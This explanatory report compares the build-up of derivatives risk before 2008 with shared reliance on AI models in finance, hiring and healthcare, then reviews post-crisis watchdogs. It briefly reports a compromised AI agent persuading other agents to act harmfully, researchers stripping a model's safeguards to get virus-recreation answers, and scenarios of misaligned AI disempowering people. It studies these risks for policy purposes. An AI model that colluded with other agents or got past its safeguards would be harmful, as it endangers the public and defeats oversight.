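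| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 45.0% | 54.2% |
| Firm uses its recruiter | 40.8% | 45.8% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both buy it. Each then has a 45% chance of hiring the excellent candidate, less than the 45.8% it would have had if both had kept their recruiters. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the excellent candidate last, neither firm hires that person. With separate recruiters, the second firm might correct the first one's mistake.

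The loss here is small, and it disappears if the algorithm is right more than 75% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves an upper bound on the loss in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves the question open for other models of monoculture.

Average quality can stay the same while every firm rejects the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random from a varied set, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, the figure would be 75%. Peng and Garg, two of Kim's colleagues on the paper, had argued in 2024 that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because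 those who get offers have more firms to choose from and about as many people are hired overall.

Lending could work the same way. A sound business that one bank wrongly rejects can usually apply to another, but the second bank will probably reject it too if it uses the same model. Rejecting one business hardly affects the economy, but if the model misjudged a whole industry, every bank using it could stop lending to that industry at once.

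### Why adding more agents does not help

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves that when agents run on the same foundation model, a shared fault creates a minimum level of risk that remains however many agents there are. Nagaraj and Lee are Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity.

In their numerical illustration, each agent's own mistakes cause an average loss of 0.15 units. On 3% of occasions, a fault in the shared model costs every agent 1 more unit, which raises the average loss to 0.18 units. They measure the danger by the average loss per agent on the worst 5% of occasions.

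With thousands of agents, losses from individual mistakes average out to 0.15 per agent on every occasion, but losses from the shared fault do not average out. The shared fault occurs on three of every five of the worst occasions, raising the loss per agent from 0.15 to 1.15. The average loss on the worst occasions is therefore 0.75, about four times the overall average. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the shared fault, the average loss on the worst occasions would fall towards 0.15 as the number of agents grew.

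Using several models helps in this calculation, but less than one might hope. With the same figures, splitting the agents equally between two models that fail independently lowers the 0.75 to 0.66, and splitting them equally among ten lowers it to about 0.32. The reduction would be smaller if the models made similar mistakes.

Nagaraj and Lee also describe two ways that agents running on different models could fail together. In one, agents copy their neighbours' behaviour more under stress, which spreads harm. In the other, a compromised agent persuades others to help it. If each compromised agent corrupts an average of 0.8 others through technical links, the attack dies out. If it also persuades an average of 0.4 more to take the same harmful action, the total of 1.2 is enough for the attack to spread to about 31% of agents. A firewall between two banks' computers might not stop one bank's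 agent from sending a convincing message to the other bank's agent.

All these numbers are illustrative, not estimated from real firms, and the idea that agents copy one another more under stress is still untested. The proof about shared faults needs much weaker assumptions. It resembles a result that banks already use for loans, with a recession in place of the shared fault.

### Is one well-tested model safer?

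Ten banks that share a model can spend on testing it what they would have spent on testing ten. Suppose this cuts the failure rate from 1% of days to 0.1%. Each bank then has a failure about one day every three years instead of three or four days a year. But each failure now affects all ten banks at once, and this happens about nine times as often as three or more separate models would fail on the same day if their failures were independent. The shared model would have to be about 88 times as reliable as each separate one for these two rates to be equal.

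The better choice depends on what the model does. If it drafts letters to customers, ten banks can easily manage without it on the same day, so they should use the more reliable model. If the banks need it to release payments, a rare failure at all ten at the same time could do more harm than many separate failures.

A provider can also repair a shared product everywhere at once. Google corrected the London controller on the day of the outage and gave itself until mid-November to check similar sites worldwide. A provider that sees attacks on all ten banks may spot a new trick sooner than any one bank could. Small banks benefit most because they cannot afford good security teams of their own.

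However, central changes can spread faults as well as repairs, as Microsoft's upgrade did. A provider can reduce this danger by trying each change on a few customers first. A shared model is also a more attractive target, because an attacker who finds one trick can use it at all ten banks. A repair can't recover a payment that a thief has already moved beyond reach. Nagaraj and Lee argue that when nobody can undo a harm, firms have to prevent the action that causes it or expose fewer agents to the same fault.

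### What a second supplier costs

A bank with a second supplier pays for another contract, tests two models instead of one, and gives another company access to sensitive data. Its staff have to keep the second model ready even though they rarely use it. The second model may also be less accurate or run in the same data centre as the first.

If two suppliers fail independently, each on 1% of days, a bank loses both on only 0.01% of days. But if all ten banks switch to the same second supplier at once, it may not have enough computers to serve them, as happened in Google's neighbouring zones. A bank that wants a dependable backup has to reserve capacity in advance and pay for it even when it isn't using it.

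A bank can reasonably decide that a second supplier is not worth the money, even when it would be worth it for the economy. Suppose a day without screening costs each bank £1 million, and a day when all ten fail costs their customers another £20 million. If the banks share one model and it fails on 3.65 days a year, a second supplier saves each bank at most £3.65 million a year. At a price of £5 million, no bank will buy it. But if all ten did, they could prevent almost £110 million of losses for £50 million, with two-thirds of the savings going to their customers. Nagaraj and Lee similarly conclude that each firm spends too little on defences against cyberattacks because part of the benefit goes to others.

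Banks could avoid the cost of a second advanced model by keeping an older screening program that follows fixed rules, such as holding any large payment to a new account. It would miss more fraud and delay more honest customers, but it would not share the AI model's faults. Staff would still have to update the rules and practise using them, and a bank that has cut most of its payments team may struggle to review the payments the program holds.

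## Where does the comparison between derivatives and AI break down?

Reliance on AI is harder to add up than derivatives exposure. When a bank signs a swap, it knows who the other party is, what sum the payments depend on and when the contract ends. If it screens payments with an AI model, it has a supplier and a monthly bill, but neither shows how much the bank could lose if the model failed. Some other differences make AI look safer than derivatives, and several make it look safer in some ways and riskier in others.

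### No amount, no counterparty, no end date

To measure total reliance on a model, officials have to know who uses it. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that the United States registers cars, pesticides and medical devices but not AI models. China registers algorithms and chatbots. American officials can see the AI inside a medical device, but not the general-purpose model that a hospital uses for its paperwork.

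Even with a register, regulators would need a unit of measurement. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from bank regulation and proposes "effective compute-at-risk", which multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model acts and one for how widely it reaches. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train and scored 0.2 for independence and 0.1 for reach would total 2 × 10²⁴. If a model that took 10²⁴ operations were used by more organisations than any other, it might score 0.8 for independence and 1 for reach, but its total would be only 8 × 10²³. The measure could rank a small model that is widely used below a huge one that few people use. Hacker and colleagues make the same criticism of the AI Act.

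Meng and Chen propose an AI Monoculture Index for finance. It multiplies AI use, similarity and price feedback, which are three of the four terms in their formula for how losses grow. It leaves out the fourth term, how far an order moves the price, which is doubtful. Their estimates put the index at about 0.12. But a health regulator could not use it, because hospitals have no market prices to create the feedback.

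Derivatives had official totals, but these were a poor guide to the danger. The swaps that ruined AIG were a tiny fraction of the market. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes a similar problem with credit ratings. Investors and regulators treated everything rated AAA as low risk, from corporate bonds to the top layers of securities made from much riskier debts, and this hid the build-up of risk. A single index of AI use could mislead people in the same way.

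The lack of a fixed term also has an advantage, because a bank can usually stop using a model if it still has another way to do the work, whereas a ten-year swap binds both sides even if one regrets it.

### Money losses and other failures

When a derivative loses money, one firm owes another. Capital can absorb the loss, and a government can lend to a firm that runs short, as the US government did with AIG. An AI failure may instead be a wrong answer, an outage or an unauthorised action. Extra capital would help a bank pay compensation, but it would not restart the model or recover data that an agent had sent to the wrong person.

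An AI outage usually ends within hours or days, and using a model does not in itself involve the heavy borrowing that made modest mortgage losses so destructive in 2008. To do comparable damage, an AI failure would have to stop an essential service or reach firms already deep in debt. An article on interest.co.nz similarly argues that AI failures need not cause a crisis like 2008 if regulators act urgently, for example by making financial firms show they could survive the loss of a major cloud provider.

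The comparison is more convincing for outages than for errors. The demands for collateral that drained AIG's cash also revealed that something was wrong. A hospital gets no such signal if a model becomes slightly worse at summarising patients' notes. The errors could continue for months without causing a panic or prompting anyone to look for them.

### Louder warnings, faster change

Warnings about AI are louder and more public than the early warnings about derivatives. Nicodemus reported in the trade publication Compliance Week that Hsu, the bank regulator, had compared AI to derivatives. But officials also warned publicly about derivatives in the early 1990s, and their concern had faded by the end of the decade, a change Lockwood sums up in her title, *From bombs to boons*.

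People who warn about AI also disagree about what to fear. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that experts will reach a consensus, because those experts start from different views of how the technology will develop. Some remedies conflict. Restricting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a dangerous one, but it would leave everyone else dependent on those companies.

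AI also changes much faster than banking. Bank supervisors can ask for more capital when lending grows unusually fast compared with the economy, a cycle that takes years. Mehta proposes a similar approach for AI, using an index that tracks surges in capability over weeks or a few quarters. Certain test results would also tighten the controls immediately. The scheme covers systems that AI companies use internally, so it would not yet cover agents used by a bank or a hospital.

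The speed at which firms replace AI models is mostly bad for regulators, since a model they have studied for a year may no longer be in use when they finish. But it can also remove old faults sooner, because firms replace models long before long-term swaps would expire. Derivatives changed more slowly, and regulation still failed, although officials had about fifteen years between the first prominent warnings and the crisis.

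### Courts, software, hospitals and hiring

Outside finance, the best-documented examples involve many small decisions whose combined effect was hard to see. In some American courts, software estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and a judge may consider the score when deciding on bail. Each score concerns one person, so a pattern of errors appears only when someone compares thousands of scores with what the defendants later did.

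The news organisation ProPublica made such a comparison in 2016 and concluded that one program was biased, which its developer disputed. Hadfield credits the investigation with helping to start research and regulation on the subject. This suggests that no public body had been routinely making the comparison. The unfairness to defendants built up unseen, but the courts kept working, so this was not a systemic failure in the financial sense.

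After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, users of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, began posting answers it had written, which looked reliable but were often wrong. No single answer was dangerous, but there were too many of them. As the legal scholar Noam Kolt recounts in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the site could not check each one, so it banned them all. It could act quickly because one company could see the whole site and change its rules, whereas nobody had that position in the derivatives market.

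Programming in general has no such owner. Kolt cites research showing that AI tools are more likely to write flawed code when given code that already contains flaws. A company could add to its old mistakes this way without any one change looking serious. However, software companies have long experience finding errors that others missed. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how companies pay outsiders to report flaws and use automated tools that find far more than people could. Attackers had the same tools, but defenders benefited from knowing their own systems better.

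The case for a build-up in hospitals and hiring depends more on scenarios. Kolt mentions medical chatbots that encouraged self-harm, but those were faults in individual products. Utah's prescribing pilot is small and has planned checks. In hiring, Hacker and colleagues describe how one biased model could affect many employers at once, and simulations by Kim and colleagues show how every employer could reject the same applicants. Neither shows that this has happened in a real labour market. Systemic risk would be more serious in hospitals, because patients cannot wait for treatment while a shared system is repaired.

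### Could small harms add up to a catastrophe?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) extends the idea of a slow build-up to society as a whole. She compares two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. On the "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe suddenly. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

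She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has destroyed trust in the news, and household devices have given criminals new ways to attack computer networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments cannot cooperate because nobody trusts official information. Regional conflicts grow into wars. The attack does so much damage because the earlier problems have removed society's means of recovering.

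Kasirzadeh answers two objections to her theory. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The second is that the theory may be too complex to yield predictions. She considers this a reason for better monitoring, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing what they find, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. This second reply is weaker because she does not work out where the critical thresholds lie, and without them a monitoring body could count disruptions but could not tell how close a collapse was.

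*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that such theories include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs or their privacy may protest, change governments or refuse to use the technology. The gap is serious, but Jedlička overstates it. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and for public resistance to surveillance, but in her account governments respond to that resistance with more surveillance. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could gradually increase inequality, weaken democracy and concentrate power. They consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

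### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that needs no sudden trigger. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did most of the work, these reasons to serve people would weaken. The paper compares this with states that are funded by oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

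This could happen without anyone planning it. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision might lose business to one that did not, and countries would face similar pressure from rivals. Attempts to fix one problem could also worsen another. For example, if the state supported people who had lost their jobs, they would depend on a state that no longer relied on their taxes.

The economy might grow quickly throughout, so a body that watched only for crashes would miss the change. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, along with how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much it spends without supervision. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

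Evidence that it has begun is limited. The article on interest.co.nz reports that IBM replaced hundreds of people in its human resources department, where AI handles 94% of routine tasks. But in 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan pointed to figures showing American unemployment below 5% and employment rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Still, employment figures might not reveal the problem early. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people working with AI will outcompete people working alone before AI replaces either. If those teams' work drifted away from human values, the people in them would still count as employed.

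*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the strong economic objection that even if wages disappeared, people would still own companies and shares, and governments could tax whatever AI earned. Power might then concentrate among a few owners and officials, but humanity as a whole would not lose it. The essay argues that everyone would lose power only if AI systems were misaligned, meaning they did not do what people wanted. The essay's guess is that, with well-aligned AI, this loss of power by everyone is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Concentrated power would still be terrible for most people, so the objection changes the danger more than it removes it.

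A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, speaking for the original paper's authors, replies that loyal AI advisers might not be enough. Countries in an arms race could each have an excellent AI diplomat and still fail to agree, because cleverer negotiators can also find cleverer ways to threaten one another. The commenter is unsure whether cooperation would become easier or harder.

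Laws might protect people even if their work lost its value. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that this depends on who enforces them. Institutions that deter conflict by making it lead to losses would stop working if those losses became small compared with what AI could produce. Once people had lost their leverage, they would have to trust whoever enforced any law that still bound AI. The paper's conclusions depend on its model, though. In the version it uses for calculations, AI would not need to be perfectly aligned if human productivity rose as fast as AI's abilities.

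*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests waiting, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond with better tools. The history of derivatives is a reason for caution about waiting, because years of quiet growth made officials less willing to act and existing rules harder to change.

### Regulating the technology itself

In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue that governments should regulate AI as a technology, starting with its research and development, as well as its particular uses. They use "systemic" to mean this broad scope, not the risk that trouble spreads between firms.

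They give four reasons. First, some dangers, such as unpredictability, exist wherever people use highly capable AI. Second, writing a separate law for each danger would be slow and leave gaps. Third, developers cannot ensure that people use a general-purpose model as intended, and copies are hard to recall. They cite outside programmers who had connected language models to other software, in one case to build a system for spreading disinformation. Fourth, some harms will be new, so lawmakers cannot list them in advance. Their article opens with an experiment that raises wider doubts about control. Researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million, and the model then answered a question about recreating a deadly virus.

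Because nobody can reliably estimate AI's costs and benefits, Arbel and colleagues recommend giving priority to avoiding the worst outcomes. Among other measures, they propose that regulators approve new systems before release. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that regulators often cannot identify the risks before people use a system. They also warn that limiting who can build or distribute AI would create single points of failure. Strict licensing could therefore increase the shared dependency that makes systemic failure more likely.

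Approval before release would also leave a gap, because a regulator could test ten models and find each one safe without learning that every hospital had chosen the same one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise concludes that much of the work of managing a gradual loss of control would have to happen after release, in how society adopts AI.

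Hadfield's proposed register comes closer to filling this gap. Developers would tell the government confidentially about their most advanced models, including how they trained and tested them, and business customers would have to check that a model was registered. Those checks could help show where firms use each model, if the government kept records of them. Officials could also suspend a model's registration to stop its use quickly. But if thousands of firms relied on that model, the suspension would cause the simultaneous failure that regulators wanted to avoid.

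### Can ordinary rules correct harms as they appear?

Existing law often works well when a harm is visible and has an obvious cause. Air Canada was held liable for its chatbot's bad advice, and a hospital can stop using a faulty device. Such corrections are cheaper than licensing every model, and officials can base them on evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think liability suits AI better than rules made in advance, but they acknowledge that the cause of a harm is often hard to prove and that the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful products.

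Small, scattered harms are a bigger problem. Suppose a screening tool wrongly costs 2,000 people £500 each. If a lawsuit costs £20,000, none of them will sue alone, even though together they have lost £1 million. They could sue as a group, but someone would first have to discover the pattern. Liability also fails if a supplier causes more damage than it can pay for, which could happen if its model failed at hundreds of firms on the same day.

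Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to combine liability with resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. They think measures such as early-warning systems, rules for reporting harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers would help however AI develops. In their 2026 essay, they concede that governments have underinvested in resilience. They think officials find it easier to restrict a few AI companies than to pass laws, find money and get many agencies to work together.

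## Have the watchdogs set up after 2008 caught later build-ups?

After the 2008 crisis, governments set up several bodies to watch the financial system as a whole. They also made dealers report their derivatives trades, an idea Brooksley Born had raised in 1998. Supervisors have since failed to act in time on three build-ups of risk, although in each case they held information that pointed to the danger. Archegos, an American investment firm, collapsed in 2021 after making huge bets through swaps. British pension funds' borrowing nearly broke the government bond market in 2022, and Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023.

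### Five bodies with different powers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the crisis, created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). The Treasury secretary chairs the council and the heads of the main financial regulators vote on it, much as in the smaller President's Working Group. The Act also created the Office of Financial Research (OFR) to collect data and study risks for the council. Britain gave a job similar to the council's to a committee of its central bank, and the EU gave one to a board of central bankers and supervisors. In 2009 the G20 group of large economies set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together officials from many countries.

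| Body | Data | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| FSOC (United States) | What the OFR and member agencies collect | Can put a non-bank firm under Federal Reserve supervision, but otherwise mostly recommends |
| OFR (United States) | Can compel financial firms to supply data | None over how firms behave |
| Financial Policy Committee (UK) | The Bank of England's supervisory and market data | Sets a capital buffer for banks, can direct regulators on some matters and advises on others |
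| European Systemic Risk Board (EU) | Data from EU and national authorities, including derivatives trade reports | Issues warnings and recommendations, which the recipients must follow or explain why not |
| FSB (international) | What member countries supply | Agrees standards but cannot enforce them |

The American council has rarely used its powers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), it has formally recommended a reform to a member agency only once in 15 years, for money market funds in 2012. It put four firms under Federal Reserve supervision in 2013 and 2014: AIG, Prudential, MetLife and GE Capital. All four had been released by 2018. Before its release, GE Capital sold $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term borrowing by 86%, which suggests that the power can make a firm safer. MetLife won its release in court, and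 the council released Prudential even though the insurer's assets had grown.

Such a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including the Treasury secretary's, so policy changes with the administration. The council made these decisions harder in 2019 and easier in 2023. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) proposes to address risky activities across the market before singling out any company. In *Back to the Future* (2026), the law firm Debevoise expects this to make bringing a company under supervision slower and harder. The council was still working on the final version in July, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026). The approach makes sense when many companies share a risky practice, but it depends on another regulator having authority over that practice and choosing to use it.

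The Office of Financial Research (OFR) has shrunk sharply. *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* (Kutler, 2026) reports that it had 205 employees in January 2025 and 109 by the end of September. The OFR's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* puts its staff at 72 for 2026 and its planned spending for 2027 at $62 million, down from $119 million in 2024. Large financial institutions pay for the office through fees, so the cuts do not reduce the federal deficit (GovExec, 2026). Republicans tried to close the office in 2025, arguing that it duplicated other agencies' work, but the attempt failed on a point of Senate procedure.

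The charge of duplication is unconvincing. The office recently began collecting data on a large part of the repo market, in which firms borrow for short periods against bonds. This let regulators see over $5 trillion of lending for the first time, on top of the $7 trillion they could already see. But the office has shut down a shared computer system, launched in 2023, that let the council's member agencies analyse their data together. That system directly addressed the problem of separate agencies holding information that nobody combines.

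The council has cut its own staff too. A U.S. Treasury budget document limits its secretariat to 19 people. The council approved a $9.3 million budget at its September 2026 meeting and heard that the financial system "remains resilient", according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

Britain's Financial Policy Committee comes closest to having the data, mandate, independence and power that an early-warning body needs. It has faced a different kind of pressure, because the government asked it to look for ways finance could support growth. In December 2025 the Bank of England said the committee had lowered its benchmark for banks' capital from about 14% to 13% of their risk-weighted assets. The committee's reasons included safer assets and better measurement of risk, and it kept a separate 2% buffer that it can release in a downturn.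 But it had judged that risks increased during 2025, and its analysis put 13% near the bottom of the range that best supports long-term growth.

The two remaining bodies rely on persuasion. The European Systemic Risk Board issued its first general warning about the EU's financial system in September 2022. The Financial Stability Board met in Basel in November 2026 and voiced concern about the debt funding AI investment, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026).

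### Trade reports, clearing, stress tests and credit gaps

In 2009 G20 leaders agreed that dealers should report all over-the-counter derivatives to central databases and put standard contracts through clearing houses. European dealers began reporting in 2014. Clearing houses now handle roughly three-quarters of interest rate derivatives by notional amount. Clearing makes one dealer's failure less likely to ruin others, but it also means many firms may have to find cash on the same day when prices move sharply. The American council placed eight clearing and payment systems under stricter rules in 2012, and all eight were still under them in 2025.

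In a stress test, supervisors imagine a severe recession, estimate each bank's losses and check whether it would have enough capital left. The test can only find dangers that the scenario includes. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 in September 2026 to seek public comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years. Outsiders may spot errors in the models, and banks will face fewer sudden changes in their capital requirements. But averaging also delays warnings. If a bank's projected losses rose from 3% of its assets one year to 5% the next, the two-year average would be 4%.

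The best-known early-warning indicator is the credit gap, which compares the debts of households and businesses, as a share of GDP, with their long-run trend. If the trend is 150% and the actual figure is 165%, the gap is 15 percentage points. A large gap often means that lending has grown faster than borrowers' ability to repay.

The indicator gives many false alarms. In 2002 Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), tested it on past crises. With the best threshold, it caught about four crises in five but gave a warning in nearly a fifth of the years when no crisis followed. A country that has one crisis every 25 years would get about four years of false warnings for each crisis. In 2018 the BIS's indicators pointed to danger in Canada, China and Hong Kong, but none of the three had a banking crisis in the next few years.

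A false alarm does little harm if the response is a small increase in banks' capital, but repeated false alarms make the next warning easier to dismiss. The gap also measures the debts of a whole economy, so it can't show a danger within one fund or bank.

### Archegos, 2021

Archegos was a family office, a firm that invests a wealthy family's money. It bet on share prices by signing total return swaps with dealers. These work like the equity swaps that, in 2000, American regulators had let banks hedge with shares. If a dealer asks for a 20% deposit, a client with $100 million can bet on $500 million of shares. If the dealer asks for 7.5%, the same client can bet on $1.3 billion of shares, but a 7.5% fall in their price wipes out the deposit.

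ESMA's *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), a study by the EU's markets regulator, describes how Archegos spread similar bets among several dealers. Each dealer knew about its own swaps but not the total. As a family office, Archegos was exempt from the reports that American law requires hedge funds to file. Investors who held more than 5% of a company had to disclose their shares but not their swaps. American rules for reporting swaps of this kind took effect only in November 2021, more than seven months after Archegos collapsed.

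European dealers, however, had been reporting their trades with Archegos all along. ESMA found that the notional amount of Archegos's swaps with dealers in the EU and neighbouring countries rose by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March 2021. By late February, five shares made up 80% of its bets on rising prices. Its bet on one of them grew to 35 times its August size, and dealers bought that share to hedge the swaps, which probably helped to push up its price.

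On 22 March one of the shares fell by nearly 7%, and others followed. Archegos could not pay what it owed and defaulted on 26 March. The dealers then sold the shares they had held as hedges, which drove prices down further. They lost more than $10 billion, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. The damage went no further because markets were otherwise calm and the banks had enough capital.

ESMA's study shows that supervisors could have seen the build-up, but ESMA already knew which firm to look for. A supervisor in February 2021 would have had to pick out Archegos from a vast number of other traders. The EU's data had also just become less complete, because British banks, which had reported most of the trades, stopped reporting to the EU at the end of 2020. As a result, Archegos's total appeared to drop at first.

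Risk officers at financial firms doubted that the reports would prevent a repeat, according to *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* (2022). Only supervisors could see each client's total, so the reports could not help a dealer decide how much to lend. Supervisors could tell dealers when a client has large bets elsewhere, though this would reveal some of the client's trading to its competitors.

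The dealers also had their own warning signs. Archegos had lost 53% of its value during 2017 and 44% during 2019, and its owner's previous fund had settled an insider trading case. Yet in 2019 the average deposit that Credit Suisse held on its swaps with Archegos fell from 20% to 7.5%. A dealer that accepted such small deposits from an obviously risky client might have ignored better data too.

### British pension funds, 2022

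Many British pension schemes owe fixed payments for decades. When interest rates fall, a scheme has to set aside more money today to cover those payments. To protect themselves, schemes invested in funds that borrowed to buy long-term government bonds (gilts) or used interest rate swaps to similar effect.

Suppose such a fund has £100 million of capital, borrows £200 million and buys £300 million of gilts. If long-term interest rates rise by one percentage point, the gilts might lose a fifth of their value, or £60 million. The fund now has £240 million of gilts and £40 million of capital, so its gilts are worth six times its capital instead of three. To get back to three, it has to either get £40 million in cash from its pension schemes or sell half its gilts. The schemes may be no worse off overall, because higher rates also reduce the cost of their future pensions, but they have to find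 the cash immediately.

On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Long-term interest rates rose by more than a percentage point within days. Many funds had to sell gilts at once, which pushed prices down and forced further sales. The Bank of England began buying gilts on 28 September and bought about £19 billion worth over the next two and a half weeks.

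The Financial Policy Committee had seen this danger by 2018, when it examined whether pension funds and similar investors could meet demands for cash if interest rates rose by one percentage point. It found that they generally could. The rise in 2022 was larger and much faster, and some funds served many small pension schemes, whose trustees could not send money in time. Even if the committee had tested a larger rise, it could only have made recommendations to the pensions regulator, and Irish and Luxembourg authorities supervised many of the funds.

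After the crisis, regulators required the funds to be able to withstand a much larger rise in rates. ESMA has since found that limits on the funds' interest rate risk made them more resilient and led some to borrow less, according to RegTech Analyst's *ESMA flags systemic risks from leveraged AIFs and VaR UCITS funds*.

A similar danger now comes from hedge funds that borrow heavily to trade government bonds. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that many of them follow similar strategies in several countries. It cites evidence from market participants that hedge fund sales contributed to a recent rise in French government borrowing costs, though there was little effect on gilts. This time the Bank's Financial Policy Committee has identified the mechanism while the borrowing is still in place, but it has not removed the danger.

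### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

Silicon Valley Bank had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. The bank did not have to deduct most of the losses from its capital because it planned to keep the bonds until they matured. But its published accounts showed the losses, which at the end of 2022 were about $15 billion, almost as much as the bank's equity of $16 billion. Most deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money.

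Federal Reserve examiners had noticed many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems, including weak management of interest rate risk. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory criticisms, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review, led by Michael Barr, concluded that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix the problems quickly enough.

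Stress tests would probably not have helped. Silicon Valley Bank had grown so fast that it was not yet due for the Federal Reserve's test, and the main scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates. Looser rules also contributed. In 2018 Congress raised the asset level at which banks automatically face the strictest oversight from $50 billion to $250 billion. The bank had lobbied for the change, and it had about $210 billion in assets when it failed.

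The Federal Reserve has since revised how it rates large banks. About 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets now count as well managed, far more than in 2024 (Campbell, 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). Because the method changed, the higher ratings are weak evidence that the banks have improved.

### Why Congress acts after a crisis

Gould and Van Loo explain in *Legislating for the Future* why legislators find it hard to prevent crises. A new rule immediately imposes costs on a few large firms, which can afford lobbyists, while its benefits are spread across the whole population and may arrive decades later. Even when a rule works, voters cannot see the crisis it prevented, so no member of Congress gets credit.

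A crisis briefly makes financial regulation easier to pass. The 2008 crisis helped elect an unusually large Democratic majority, and the Dodd-Frank Act then passed the Senate by 60 votes to 39. It needed all 60 to overcome Senate rules that let a minority block most bills. Eight years later, Congress loosened the law with votes from both parties, and a banking trade group spent $125,000 on advertisements thanking one senator for helping.

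Gould and Van Loo see similar pressures behind the Commodity Futures Modernization Act (CFMA) of 2000. The energy company Enron lobbied Senator Phil Gramm to keep exemptions for energy derivatives in the bill. Gramm had received campaign contributions from Enron, and his wife sat on its board.

The legal scholar Roberta Romano instead argues from this pattern that legislators in a crisis grab ready-made proposals that often do not fit the problem, and she favours laws that expire unless Congress renews them. Gould and Van Loo accept that bad rules do harm but think Congress is more likely to do too little than too much. Their argument about this general tendency is persuasive, but it cannot show that any particular rule does more good than harm.

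### Which design features helped?

Bank capital did most to contain the losses from Archegos, even though nobody had predicted the collapse. Warnings also failed to prevent the gilt crisis, but Britain benefited from having its watchdog inside the central bank, which had the market knowledge and money to act within days and limit the damage.

Gould and Van Loo want Congress to write laws that work even if later officials do nothing. They propose, among other things, a strict default rule that takes effect if an agency misses a deadline. Congress did this with hazardous waste, and the Environmental Protection Agency then met its deadlines. Such a rule could have helped with swaps on shares, for which reporting began more than 11 years after the Dodd-Frank Act. If reporting had started earlier, American regulators would at least have had records of Archegos's trades.

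They also favour automatic triggers, such as a 1991 law that restricts banks whose capital falls too low. But a trigger can fail if the number it uses is misleading. Silicon Valley Bank officially had plenty of capital until the week it failed, because the calculation left out most of its losses on bonds.

Funding through fees has protected some agencies from annual fights in Congress, as Gould and Van Loo hoped. The OFR is also funded by fees, but it is part of the Treasury and had to cut staff when the Treasury decided to shrink the office's budget. The OFR's director has a six-year term and some legal independence, but no director has completed a term, and the office has had no permanent director since 2022.

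Giving two agencies power over the same firm can help if one of them fails to act, but California's state regulator and the Federal Reserve both supervised Silicon Valley Bank, and neither made it fix its problems in time. Gould and Van Loo also suggest having one agency audit another's decisions, including decisions not to act. At Silicon Valley Bank, an auditor could have asked why 31 criticisms were still unresolved.

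## Who could catch a build-up from AI today?

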